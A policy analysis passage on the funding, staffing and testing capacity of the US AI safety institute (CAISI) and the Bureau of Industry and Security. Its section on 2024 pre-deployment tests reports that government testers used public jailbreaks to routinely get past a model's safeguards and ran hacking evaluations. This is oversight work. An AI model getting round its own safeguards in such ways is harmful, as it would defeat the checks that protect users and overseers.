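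The letter to House appropriators called for raising NIST's funding above the 2026 level. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Report* (2026) proposes $77.3 billion for Commerce, the Justice Department and the science agencies. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft of a bill, devotes a section to CAISI. Such a law could give the office a firmer legal footing, but its funding would still depend on a separate appropriation. If Congress funds NIST through another continuing resolution, CAISI's budget would probably stay near its 2026 level.

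| Fiscal year | President's request | NIST's AI budget | Institute or CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Sent before the order | Not shown separately | Up to $10 million, plus $10 million from the modernisation fund |
| 2025 | $47.7 million more for AI | $51.0 million | Not shown separately |
| 2026 | NIST cut to $831.9 million | $56.0 million | Up to $10 million |
| 2027 | $73.0 million for AI, including $27 million for CAISI | Not yet settled when NIST made the request | Not yet settled when NIST made the request |

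Schumer fairly described the first $10 million as a "down payment". Commerce had announced the institute only four months before the act passed, and an office with hardly any staff cannot sensibly spend $50 million in its first year. It first needs people who know which tests to run and which contractors to trust. The sum also matched what four senators from both parties had requested, based on their understanding of how NIST would use it. But a down payment should be followed by further funding. Congress did not approve the increase for 2025, and for 2026 it repeated the original ceiling. By then the institute was no longer new, so the argument for starting small was much weaker. NIST's slow spending in 2025 supports increasing the budget gradually, but it doesn't support keeping the same ceiling two years later.

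### How many people the money could employ

NIST's budget submission lists posts and full-time equivalents for the AI programme as a whole, but gives no separate headcount for the institute or CAISI. One full-time equivalent is a year of full-time work, which could be two people working half a year each.

| NIST's AI programme | Authorised posts | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | 81 | 67 |
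| 2026, enacted | 93 | 82 |
| 2027, requested | 127 | 111 |

These numbers include people who write standards and do research unrelated to frontier models, so CAISI's federal staff would be only part of the total. Employment costs give another way to estimate the size of that staff.

The 2027 request lists salaries for 34 new CAISI posts. After allowing for vacancies, NIST expects these to provide 25 full-time equivalents, at $3.71 million in salaries and $1.37 million in benefits, or about $203,000 each. The average for NIST's AI, quantum and biotechnology programmes combined is about $238,000. Neither figure includes computers, contracts, travel or electricity. With those included, the full $16.1 million increase comes to about $642,000 per full-time equivalent.

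| What the cost per person covers | Cost per year | People that $10 million would support |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and benefits, new CAISI posts | $203,000 | 49 |
| Salary and benefits, average of three NIST programmes | $238,000 | 42 |
| All costs of CAISI's proposed expansion | $642,000 | 16 |

The last row is the most realistic for a team that runs its own tests. Employing 49 people would leave no money for computing power, outside contractors or the research centre and consortium that the senators had in mind. These are prices for 2026 and 2027, so $10 million would have gone slightly further in 2024. The same method gives a range of 17 to 54 people for CAISI's existing $11 million, with the real number probably nearer the lower end. Sixteen or 17 people could follow a few models closely, but they would struggle to maintain separate expertise in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and the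 behaviour of AI agents while also writing guidance and dealing with other governments.

Pay makes it harder to fill the posts. NIST plans to pay most of the new scientists and engineers $143,913 a year and the most senior ones $169,279. Federal pay rules limit how far an agency can exceed such figures, and AI companies pay experienced researchers far more. Biden's order encouraged faster appointments, but these do not close the pay gap. To allow for delay, NIST assumes that a quarter of the staff time budgeted for the 34 new posts will go unfilled in the first year.

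Of those posts, 29 are for scientists, engineers and other technical staff, and five are for managers and support. The posts include five for specialists in evaluating AI and two for specialists in offensive cybersecurity. Neither biology nor chemistry appears in any of the job titles, although two "physical scientists" might cover chemistry. This suggests CAISI expects to get much of its knowledge of pathogens and toxins from elsewhere.

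Other agencies are one source of expertise. The institute set up a taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), whose members come from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* notes that the taskforce has continued to expand under CAISI. Its members have laboratory experience and access to secret information, and CAISI would struggle to hire such people at $143,913 a year. Their own agencies pay their salaries, so CAISI's headcount understates the expertise available to it. But those agencies decide how much time their people can spare and can call them back when their own work becomes urgent.

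ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* reports that in December 2025 CAISI invited AI experts from outside government to work with it as federal employees, as guest researchers or through nonprofit organisations. CAISI was expanding to carry out 17 tasks from Trump's AI Action Plan. Dividing $10 million equally among the tasks would leave less than $600,000 for each, about the full cost of one person at the rate in the 2027 request.

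Keeping staff also became a problem in early 2025. Elizabeth Kelly left the institute in February, the same month that recent hires across NIST were threatened with dismissal. Federal employees usually have weaker protection against dismissal during their first year or two, and almost everyone the institute had hired directly was that new. The threat alone can harm a small technical office, because the people who can most easily find jobs at companies are often the ones the office most needs.

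NIST's later figures show that authorised posts in its research account fell by about 8 per cent, from 2,675 in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026, while those in AI rose from 81 to 93. The totals don't show how many experienced testers left in the meantime, or whether NIST replaced them with people who had similar skills.

### The comparison with Britain

The British government initially gave £100 million (about $125 million at the time) to the taskforce that became UK AISI, more than 12 times the American institute's first appropriation. The two sums measure different things, though people often cite them together as evidence that the United States did not take the work seriously.

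The British sum was initial funding for more than one year, while the American sum covered only fiscal year 2024. If Britain had spent its £100 million evenly over two years, it would have spent a little over $60 million a year, or about six times the American sum. The American institute also received another $10 million from the modernisation fund, and it could draw on people and services that NIST and other agencies had already paid for. Comparing UK AISI with all of NIST's AI work would narrow the gap much further, but it would make the gap look too small, because NIST's $51 million in 2025 also covered standards and measurement research that had little to do with testing frontier models.

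The gap remained large after the first year. In 2025 UK AISI had a budget of roughly £66 million a year, or about $85 million, and more than 100 technical staff. Its budget was nearly eight times CAISI's $11 million in 2026, and about three times the $27 million that Trump requested for 2027. Salaries, overheads and the price of computing differ between the two countries, so the budget ratio doesn't show how much more testing UK AISI could do. The gap in staff is harder to explain by these differences. Even if CAISI had spent its entire budget on salaries and benefits, it could have employed only about half as many people as UK AISI had in technical posts.

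## What the institute could test

The best public evidence of what the institute's staff could do with a model once they had access to it comes from late 2024, when the institute and UK AISI tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

### What it takes to test a frontier model

Testers need the model while its developer can still change it, and they need time to learn how to get good work out of it. In both 2024 tests, staff began with a trial run on a practice set of tasks. They read the results by hand, looking for failures caused by their own instructions or software, and fixed what they found before running the full set. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), in their joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, warn that users with more time will probably find ways to improve the model's performance and to get past more of its safeguards. (US AISI is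 the American institute.)

Many of the tests ran the model as an agent, which could take actions as well as answer questions. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model replies with an action, such as a command to run. The software runs the command on a sealed-off virtual computer, adds the output to the record and sends everything back to the model. This continues until the model finishes or reaches a limit. A fault anywhere in this loop can make a capable model look incapable, so part of a tester's job is fixing the software.

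The tasks need answers that testers can check. In cybersecurity, both institutes used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden string of characters. Testers also need to know how people do on the same tasks. A score of 60 per cent on a set of biology questions could be alarming or trivial, depending on what biologists score. Collecting these human baselines is slow, and the American institute used figures that already existed. Its biology questions came with scores from experts with doctorates, and the organisers of hacking competitions had recorded how long the first team took to solve each challenge.

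Computing costs grow with the number of repetitions. The American institute gave each model ten attempts at each of 40 hacking challenges, with up to 100 messages per attempt. Comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three other models therefore took 1,600 attempts for one part of one test.

Tests that deal with weapons or the methods of foreign hackers can require specialists with security clearances, as well as classified rooms and networks.

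### The agreements of August 2024

The institute got access to models through voluntary agreements. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding on 29 August 2024 setting out how the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

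Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October and OpenAI released o1 on 5 December. The two institutes shared findings with each developer before the release, but NIST didn't publish the results until four weeks after Sonnet's release and about two weeks after o1's. The institutes say only that they had access to both models for "a limited period", so outsiders can't tell whether the testers had days or weeks.

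### What the two tests found

Both tests covered biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, and the Sonnet test also covered safeguards. The institutes compared Sonnet with its earlier version and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They then compared o1 with all four models, though they did not run every test on every model.

| Test | Who ran it | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (best other model) | o1 (best other model) |
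|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking tasks for a technical non-expert | UK | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Hacking tasks for an apprentice | UK | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving a machine-learning model | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The hacking scores count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. This is a reasonable measure for an attacker who can keep trying, but it doesn't show how reliable the model is. Sonnet solved one challenge in two of its ten attempts, and that counts the same as the challenges it solved every time. Across all individual attempts, it succeeded 26.5 per cent of the time.

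OpenAI's o1 solved every public challenge that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that no other model solved. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* identifies this as the one area where o1 clearly surpassed the models already on the market. But no model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes.

The test itself may have partly caused that ceiling. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that o1 kept solving challenges as it used more messages, after the other models had levelled off, so a limit of 100 messages would have held o1 back more than the others. Both institutes also spent much less on each task than paying a person to do it would cost, and they acknowledge that a determined user with a bigger budget might get more out of the models.

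For biology, the American institute used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public question set. The questions cover practical research tasks, such as reading DNA sequences, planning how to clone a gene and finding the fault in a laboratory procedure. When given software for analysing sequences, Sonnet did slightly better than the human experts on the sequence questions. It did about as well as they did on reading tables, and much worse on cloning, laboratory procedures and scientific figures.

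These results provide little evidence about weapons, because the institute tested general laboratory skills and left out knowledge useful only for causing harm. A model can also do well on multiple-choice questions by ruling out wrong answers, so for the o1 test the institute turned 200 of the sequence questions into open ones. Scores generally fell, though many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one, such as 380 instead of 379. Better evidence would come from experiments in which people attempt real laboratory work with and without the model's help, which both joint reports recommend. Without them, the American institute remained "uncertain" how o1's skills in biology would translate into danger, which is what an official reading a developer's report would most want to know.

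The safeguards test gave a clearer result. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the American institute tried publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and in most cases they worked. UK AISI added some of its own and also routinely got past the safeguards. NIST notes that other models had the same weakness and that a developer may have further protections outside the model. Even so, Anthropic learned before release that two governments had broken the safeguards they tested. NIST's summary doesn't mention any change Anthropic made as a result.

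The o1 test did not cover safeguards. The version OpenAI supplied lacked some of the protections planned for release, so testing its safeguards would have shown little about those in the public version.

### How far to trust the numbers

The institutes state in both reports that readers should not take the results as an indication that a model is safe to release. The tests also had more ordinary weaknesses, which are apparent when the two reports are compared.

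UK AISI scored the same Sonnet model in both reports. At the apprentice level, Sonnet scored 36 per cent in the first report, corresponding to five of 14 tasks, and 46 per cent in the second, corresponding to six of 13. One more solved task and one fewer task in the group raised the score by ten points, which is also the gap between Sonnet and o1 in the second report. That report's summary gives o1's score as 46 per cent, but its body and NIST's own page both give 36.

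The American test of machine-learning skills also changed between reports. Sonnet averaged 57 per cent in the first report but at most 49 per cent in the second, since that was the highest average for any model other than o1. The institute had changed how long each attempt could last and doubled the number of attempts. It retested the older models under the new conditions, so the comparison with o1 is fair, but readers can't compare scores across the two reports to see how fast models were improving.

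The tests could not reliably rank models of similar ability, but they could detect a large jump. A model that suddenly solved most of the hard challenges would have stood out despite the margin of error.

Cost limited at least one of the institute's published results. On the 33 cloning questions, the institute tried taking o1's most frequent answer out of 20, which raised o1 from below the human experts to level with them. It did not do the same for the 600 sequence questions "for cost reasons", since that would have required 12,000 answers per model instead of 660. On a single try, o1 was already close to the experts on the sequence questions, so taking its most frequent answer might have shown it matching them there too.

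Time was probably the larger constraint. The early version of o1 often made errors using tools and formatting answers, so staff had to adapt their software and rerun the full set of tests. UK AISI concluded that it did not have enough time to assess the upper limit of o1's hacking ability. More staff can share this work, but they can't extend how long a company gives them access to its model.

### Borrowed tests and borrowed experts

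All four task sets the American institute used in 2024 were public, though it corrected and adapted several. Public tasks are cheap and let other researchers check the results. But a model may have been trained on the questions and answers, in which case a high score partly measures memorization.

UK AISI filled much of this gap. Internal and outside experts had privately written 32 of its 47 hacking challenges. It also had people work alongside Sonnet to find out how much help the model needed on tasks it had failed alone. On one of these tasks, Sonnet could not write a working attack even when the tester gave it the right strategy and part of the code. UK AISI found slightly lower scores on the private challenges than on the public ones. This could mean the models had seen some of the public answers, but with so few tasks the difference could easily be due to chance.

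The American institute may have relied on public tasks as much because it was new as because its budget was small. It had received its first money only in March 2024, and a good private test can take months to write. Without the British tests, the joint results would have rested entirely on public material. But the partnership could not replace an American team. UK AISI chose not to publish its biology findings, answered to a different government, and needed the companies' cooperation as much as the American institute did.

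Experts from other US agencies helped test o1. Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks, read records of the models' attempts and judged how closely the challenges resembled real attacks. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. NIST mentions no such help in its account of the Sonnet test a month earlier.

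The institute announced TRAINS, its taskforce on national-security risks, on 20 November 2024, between the two publications. Besides the agencies already described, its founding members included ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, among them the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024). The laboratories matter because TRAINS was to cover nuclear and radiological dangers, which neither of the 2024 tests had addressed. According to NIST, members would lend expertise and equipment and conduct joint risk assessments and red-team exercises. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

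A virologist on loan can spot in an afternoon that a model's answer would fail in a real laboratory, so a small office has little reason to employ one all year for that. But the office needs permanent staff for work the virologist can't do, such as negotiating access with the developer, building and repairing the test software, and keeping results comparable from one model to the next.

The institute's consortium was much larger, with more than 280 organisations, but it was less help with any particular model. Companies, universities and other groups could contribute test methods and comment on draft guidance. They could do little to help examine an unreleased model, because Anthropic and OpenAI had promised access to the institute itself, and developers have reason not to show their next product to competitors. A company that helps write a test may also prefer one its own models will pass,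 so the institute still needed people who could judge members' contributions.

### CAISI's agreements and tests since 2025

Testing continued after the administration changed and the institute was renamed CAISI. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced unreleased models. Developers often gave CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements allow tests in classified settings, with evaluators from other agencies.

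Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit Trump's AI Action Plan, which brought the number of participating developers to five. The article describes the five as every major American frontier lab, although they do not include Meta, which also trains large models. According to the article, the centre's main work had changed little under its new name and still consisted of evaluating models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons.

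The arrangement was still fragile because participation was voluntary, CAISI had no permanent basis in law, and its leadership was unsettled. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, moved across the country and gave up Anthropic shares to become director, but lost the post after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. CAISI needs people with recent experience of frontier models, and most of them work at the few companies it tests, so a rule against such ties would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

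Most of CAISI's results are not public. NIST's budget plans assume about four published test reports on frontier models a year, far fewer than the number of evaluations it has announced. Secrecy is reasonable for an unreleased model or a working method of attack, but it means the two reports from 2024 remain unusually good evidence of the quality of the work, which the figure of 40 does not measure because it is only a count.

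NIST has also begun to address the weakness of public test questions. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. If NIST keeps that data from developers, their models can't have learned the answers in training.

### New tests after the summer of 2026

In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate system for testing the hacking abilities of frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works. A small group of national-security officials writes a classified test. The NSA director sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to each of those models before they offer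 it to selected "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The White House completed its voluntary testing framework in early August, a few weeks after AI agents broke into several companies' systems (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). It had still not released the document by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not check how the framework divides the work between the NSA and CAISI.

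The new system provides some of what the institute lacked in 2024. It sets a fixed period of thirty days, and the NSA has classified facilities and far more hacking experience than a young office in NIST. But the order's classified test covers only cyber capabilities, so CAISI is still responsible for its work on biology and chemistry.

The Federation objects that a single official both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. It proposes that the standards be assessed by federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. It also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Federation admits that its proposal would add time and cost. The office making the decision would also again rely on outside expertise.

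### How much a small office could cover

A British test from April 2026 suggests what a larger budget can buy. UK AISI had Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a network, and it completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. In 2024, UK AISI had not designed its automated tests to fully measure how well a model could plan and carry out attacks, and Sonnet failed all eight tasks in that area at apprentice level or above.

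Ten attempts is a small sample. If they were independent, three successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. But for this question the exact rate matters less than whether the model could complete all 32 steps, which it did. A set of short puzzles could not have shown this, because a model that can solve each step separately may still fail to carry out a long attack. Building a realistic network takes specialists and time, and the builders have to make it harder as models improve.

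CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations averages about two a month if it starts from the agreements of August 2024, or nearly four a month if it starts from June 2025, when Commerce renamed the institute. Either rate is respectable for an office that could afford at most about 50 people. NIST did not define what counts as an evaluation, so it is unclear how much the testing covered.

Suppose that each of the five developers with agreements releases four important models or updates a year, and that each release needs separate tests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. That makes 20 models and 60 tests a year. CAISI's past rate is roughly 24 to 44 evaluations a year. If one evaluation covers all three fields, it could examine all 20 models and have some time left for repeat evaluations. If one evaluation covers a single field, it could do between 40 and 73 per cent of the tests and would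 have to choose which models to skip.

Follow-up testing is the easiest work to drop because it needs the same staff as tests of the next unreleased model, which have a deadline. A result applies only to the version tested, and according to both 2024 reports, an updated model may behave differently. After the Sonnet test, the institutes planned longer evaluations of models already in use, which would catch both later updates and tricks that users discover after release.

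## The Bureau of Industry and Security's budget and staff

BIS had far more money and people than the institute. In fiscal year 2024 it had $191 million and 585 funded positions, including any that were vacant. But Congress provided nearly all of this for controlling exports, investigating people who evaded the controls, and keeping foreign adversaries' technology out of American networks.

### Where the new positions went

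Chuck Schumer asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine BIS after some members of Congress had questioned whether the bureau could keep up with its work. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that BIS's annual funding grew by about $97 million from fiscal year 2013 to 2024, an increase of 104 per cent, or 52 per cent after inflation. About 60 per cent of the increase came in 2022 and 2023, when BIS was enforcing new controls on Russia and setting up an office to deal with risks in technology supply chains.

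| Part of BIS | Positions, 2013 | Positions, 2024 | Vacant, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Administration (rules, licences, industry surveys) | 217 | 218 | 14 |
| Export Enforcement (investigations) | 171 | 247 | 19 |
| Technology supply-chain office | 0 | 104 | 18 |
| Other management | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| Total | 403 | 585 | 52 |

The supply-chain office received 104 of the 182 new positions and Export Enforcement received 76. Export Administration, which was to handle the AI developers' reports, received one.

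The three main offices had roughly equal numbers of vacancies, which GAO describes as evenly spread, but their vacancy rates differed. About 6 per cent of Export Administration's positions were vacant, compared with 17 per cent in the supply-chain office, which was to receive cloud companies' reports on foreign customers training large models.

BIS had been much further below full staffing when Biden signed the order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2025 President's Budget Request* lists 585 positions but only 415 full-time equivalents for fiscal year 2023, which ended a month before the order. The supply-chain office and the bureau's management together had 120 positions but only 21 full-time equivalents. Many of those positions were new that year, and anyone hired partway through it counts as less than one full-time equivalent. Even so, the supply-chain office was still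 hiring its first staff when Biden gave it more work.

### The office that handled the AI reports

The Office of Strategic Industries and Economic Security, which is part of Export Administration, handled the January 2024 survey and the proposed rule. The 2025 budget request also placed the money for developers' reports under Export Administration.

BIS did not publish a headcount for the office in its request. The nearest figure is a budget line of $6.75 million, which covers the office's defence-related work apart from reviews of foreign investment. Export Administration cost about $368,000 per position, including contracts and rent. At that rate, $6.75 million would support about 18 people. It could support up to 38 if BIS spent all of it on pay and benefits. The office may have been larger, since the budget line leaves out some of its work.

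Export Administration's work on defence industries includes conducting surveys, giving military orders priority in factories, and investigating whether imports threaten national security. These investigations, under section 232 of a 1962 trade law, can lead to tariffs. In fiscal year 2023 BIS processed about 72,000 requests for exemption from the steel and aluminium tariffs and reviewed 385 foreign-investment filings. Its budget request says an industrial study usually lasts 24 to 36 months, but elsewhere BIS has said 12 to 18 months.

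Besides trade analysts, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has engineers and scientists in Export Administration who decide which goods are dangerous enough to control. By 2023 they had helped to restrict software for designing and building genetic sequences. The bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President’s Budget Request* mentions 33 technical staff who make such judgements for enforcement cases, and includes a request for 19 more engineers, chemists and biologists. BIS therefore probably had people who could have understood a developer's account of a biological risk, but judging whether the developer had tested its model properly takes a different skill, and these people already worked full time on export controls.

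### The licence workload

BIS processed 24,782 export licence applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023, according to GAO. Export Administration had almost the same number of positions in both years, so applications per position rose from about 114 to about 174.

These ratios do not measure how busy a licensing officer was, because people in many of these positions do not process licences. They write regulations, review foreign investments, conduct surveys, train exporters and help carry out arms-control treaties. Some other work also decreased, with requests to classify goods under the export rules falling by a third and questions about which agency controlled an item falling by 84 per cent. Licence applications alone rose by 53 per cent, but the combined total of applications, these requests and questions, and decisions on whether a transaction needed a licence rose by about 34 per cent.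 Even this total counts a difficult semiconductor case the same as a routine query. GAO points out that BIS's figures do not show how long each task takes or how many people it needs.

The AI reports would have added very little to the count. Fifteen companies reporting four times a year would have sent 60 reports, and these would not have gone into the licensing officers' ordinary queue. The licensing workload matters because BIS had few people to spare. If the office had needed a biologist from the licensing side for a week, someone else would have had to take on that person's cases.

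### The money BIS requested for AI reporting

In its 2025 budget request, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked Congress for $8.9 million and ten positions for AI reporting under Biden's order, out of a total of $223.4 million and 611 positions. Most of the money was for reports from developers and owners of computing clusters, and most of the positions were for reports from cloud companies.

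The same request proposed cuts to the two programmes that would do this work. A 2023 law had capped federal spending, and BIS made the cuts to offset rising costs.

| Proposed change for 2025 | $ million | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers and cluster owners | +5.6 | 3 |
| Reports from cloud companies | +3.3 | 7 |
| Contracts for Defense Production Act surveys | −3.9 | 0 |
| Supply-chain office's classified space and contracts | −9.0 | 0 |
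| Net change | −4.1 | 10 |

The cuts would have left the survey programme and the supply-chain office with about $4.1 million less than BIS estimated they needed to continue their existing work, while they also took on the AI reports. BIS expected the survey cut to reduce the number of contractors it could move to additional rounds of questions, which quarterly AI reports would have required. The larger cut removed money for a secure room where the supply-chain office could handle classified material without interruption. BIS planned to share space elsewhere in the department instead and acknowledged that cases would take longer.

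The three positions for developers' reports were one senior trade and industry analyst and two junior ones. None of the job titles included AI, security research or biology. Only about $390,000 of the $5.6 million was for first-year salaries and benefits, and $4.8 million was for services from outside the government. BIS planned to obtain "the necessary technical expertise" through industrial data and tools, a team to check survey compliance, and a secure way to collect confidential business information. The contractors might have included people who understood model tests, but the description better fits a team that collects and organises answers than one that challenges them.

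Still, the $5.6 million budget request was large for at most 15 developers. It was more than 15 times BIS's 2019 paperwork estimate for its whole survey programme, and it is a better guide to what BIS thought the work would cost, although it also covered reports on computing clusters.

BIS warned that it would be "unable to implement" the order's reporting requirements without the increase. Agencies often describe the consequences of a refused request in the strongest terms, and BIS had already sent out its first survey using existing funds. It then proposed the quarterly rule in September 2024, before Congress had settled the 2025 budget, so it could evidently start the work without new money. It is less clear whether BIS could have kept up four rounds of reporting a year, because Trump revoked the order before it had to try.

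Congress never approved the increase. The full-year continuing resolution of March 2025 kept BIS at $191 million, the same as in 2023 and 2024. BIS had calculated that it would need another $18.2 million in 2025 to cover higher pay, shared departmental services and other costs of its existing programmes. Level funding therefore meant doing less work or employing fewer people, even without the AI reports.

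### Information systems

Officials from the Defense, Energy and State departments review many export licence applications alongside BIS, but GAO found that they often could not easily see the relevant files. BIS processes applications in an unclassified database and sends them to the other agencies through a classified Defense Department system. It keeps reports on the reliability of foreign buyers on a separate classified website that outsiders need permission to use, and sends other documents by classified e-mail.

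Energy Department officials told GAO that they did not always know when a report on a buyer existed, because BIS did not upload these reports to the shared system. Some reviewers had recommended refusing a licence just to start the formal dispute process, in which BIS would have to show them more information.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used a licence application system from 2006 and an investigations system from 2008. In its 2025 budget request, BIS described both as "buckling" under the workload and warned of significant cybersecurity weaknesses. Setting up a search for a suspicious company or group, including usable shipping data, took an average of 59 hours. BIS asked for $4 million for better data and analysis, which it expected to cut the setup time to about two hours.

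The bureau also asked for $3.5 million to start replacing the two old systems. However, it proposed cutting $5.3 million from other computing and telecommunications contracts, so its total spending on this kind of technology support would have fallen by nearly $1.8 million. The bureau said that, as one consequence, it could not finish moving its records to the newer licensing database.

With these systems, BIS had reason to be careful with files describing how companies protect their model weights. It had also struggled to share information with three departments that had an established role in its decisions. NIST had no such role, and BIS would have had to create a way to send it AI reports.

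But GAO studied export licensing, not the survey programme, which would have collected the AI reports outside the licence system. Part of the $5.6 million was for a secure way to collect them. Developers would have filed at most 60 reports a year, which BIS could have kept on a few isolated computers. Poor search tools matter much less for 60 reports than for 38,000 licence files.

GAO also described a problem that new software would not fix. Defense Department officials identified seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions agreed with other agencies, without consulting those agencies. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the licences and said the conditions were redundant or irrelevant. It may have been right about each one, but the other agencies discovered the changes only when they looked up old cases. If BIS had summarised a red-team result for NIST or the White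 House and left out a detail it considered unimportant, the recipient might not have known to ask for it.

### Budgets for 2026 and 2027

The budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to grow quickly after Trump returned to office, but AI reporting was no longer one of the reasons. The bureau's 2026 request listed only two increases, $106 million for enforcement and $6 million for technical staff to support enforcement. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reports that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the request before a House subcommittee as a matter of national security in the AI race. He was concerned about China's access to advanced chips, which BIS controls through export licences.

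| Fiscal year | Request | Outcome | Requested for AI reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $223.4 million, 611 positions | $191 million | $8.9 million, 10 positions |
| 2026 | $303 million, 830 positions | $235 million | No increase |
| 2027 | $450 million, 1,077 positions | Senate committee proposed $414.2 million | None among the announced increases |

Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) reports that the House Appropriations Committee backed the full $303 million BIS requested for 2026. The final amount was $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, a law firm's analysis. This was $44 million more than the year before, about 39 per cent of the increase BIS had requested.

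Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that BIS wanted to raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million for 2027 and enforcement positions from 299 to 669. BIS had 247 enforcement positions in 2024. Export Administration would receive $11.7 million and 38 positions for technical experts, who would mainly support enforcement cases. Kessler did not mention reports from AI developers. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes most of the total increase.

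Kessler also requested another $20 million for tariff investigations. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, another law firm's analysis, puts the number of new analysts for this work at 40. BIS had opened more than a dozen investigations since January 2025, covering products from semiconductors to lumber. These investigations belong to the same area of Export Administration's work as the industrial surveys. If a later President revived the AI reports, this area might have more analysts than it did in 2024, but many of them would be busy with tariffs.

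Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told House appropriators that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Kessler's figures partly support this. BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, although a few large cases can account for most of a year's total. Nobody could make the same argument for analysts who read AI safety reports, because their success might consist of noticing a danger early, which would bring in no money.

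More money also does not guarantee that the whole bureau will work faster. *More Guards, No Guides* criticises BIS for saying nothing about reducing its licence backlog, and cites reports that the bureau held up some licences in 2025 and told staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants. In its 2026 request, BIS also planned a "leaner organization" within Export Administration, with fewer licence requirements and more attention to the riskiest exports.

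### How many people BIS needed

Kessler told the House committee that BIS's resources were "spread too thin" and that its enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Congress to grant the 2027 increase. Their case is strongest for enforcement. In its 2026 request, BIS estimated that its field agents handled 23 cases each, compared with six to ten for agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations.

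GAO agreed that the demands on BIS were growing and warned that the bureau might struggle to do its work without the right staff, but it criticized BIS for being unable to show how many people it needed. BIS last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016, for its 2018 to 2022 budgets, but GAO found no mention of the plan in the bureau's budget requests after 2017. Officials could not explain what had happened to the plan because the employees involved had left. When GAO asked how BIS had chosen the number of positions in its annual requests, the bureau provided no analysis. It described a staffing model behind a March 2024 assessment but did not provide the model itself.

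BIS officials replied that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from planning further ahead, and that legal limits on spending often led them to ask for substantially fewer people than they wanted. Those limits, which the 2025 cuts illustrate, reasonably explain why a request might understate BIS's needs, but they don't explain the missing analysis. A bureau that expects to receive less than it needs has even more reason to know which jobs matter most. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to prepare a long-term plan.

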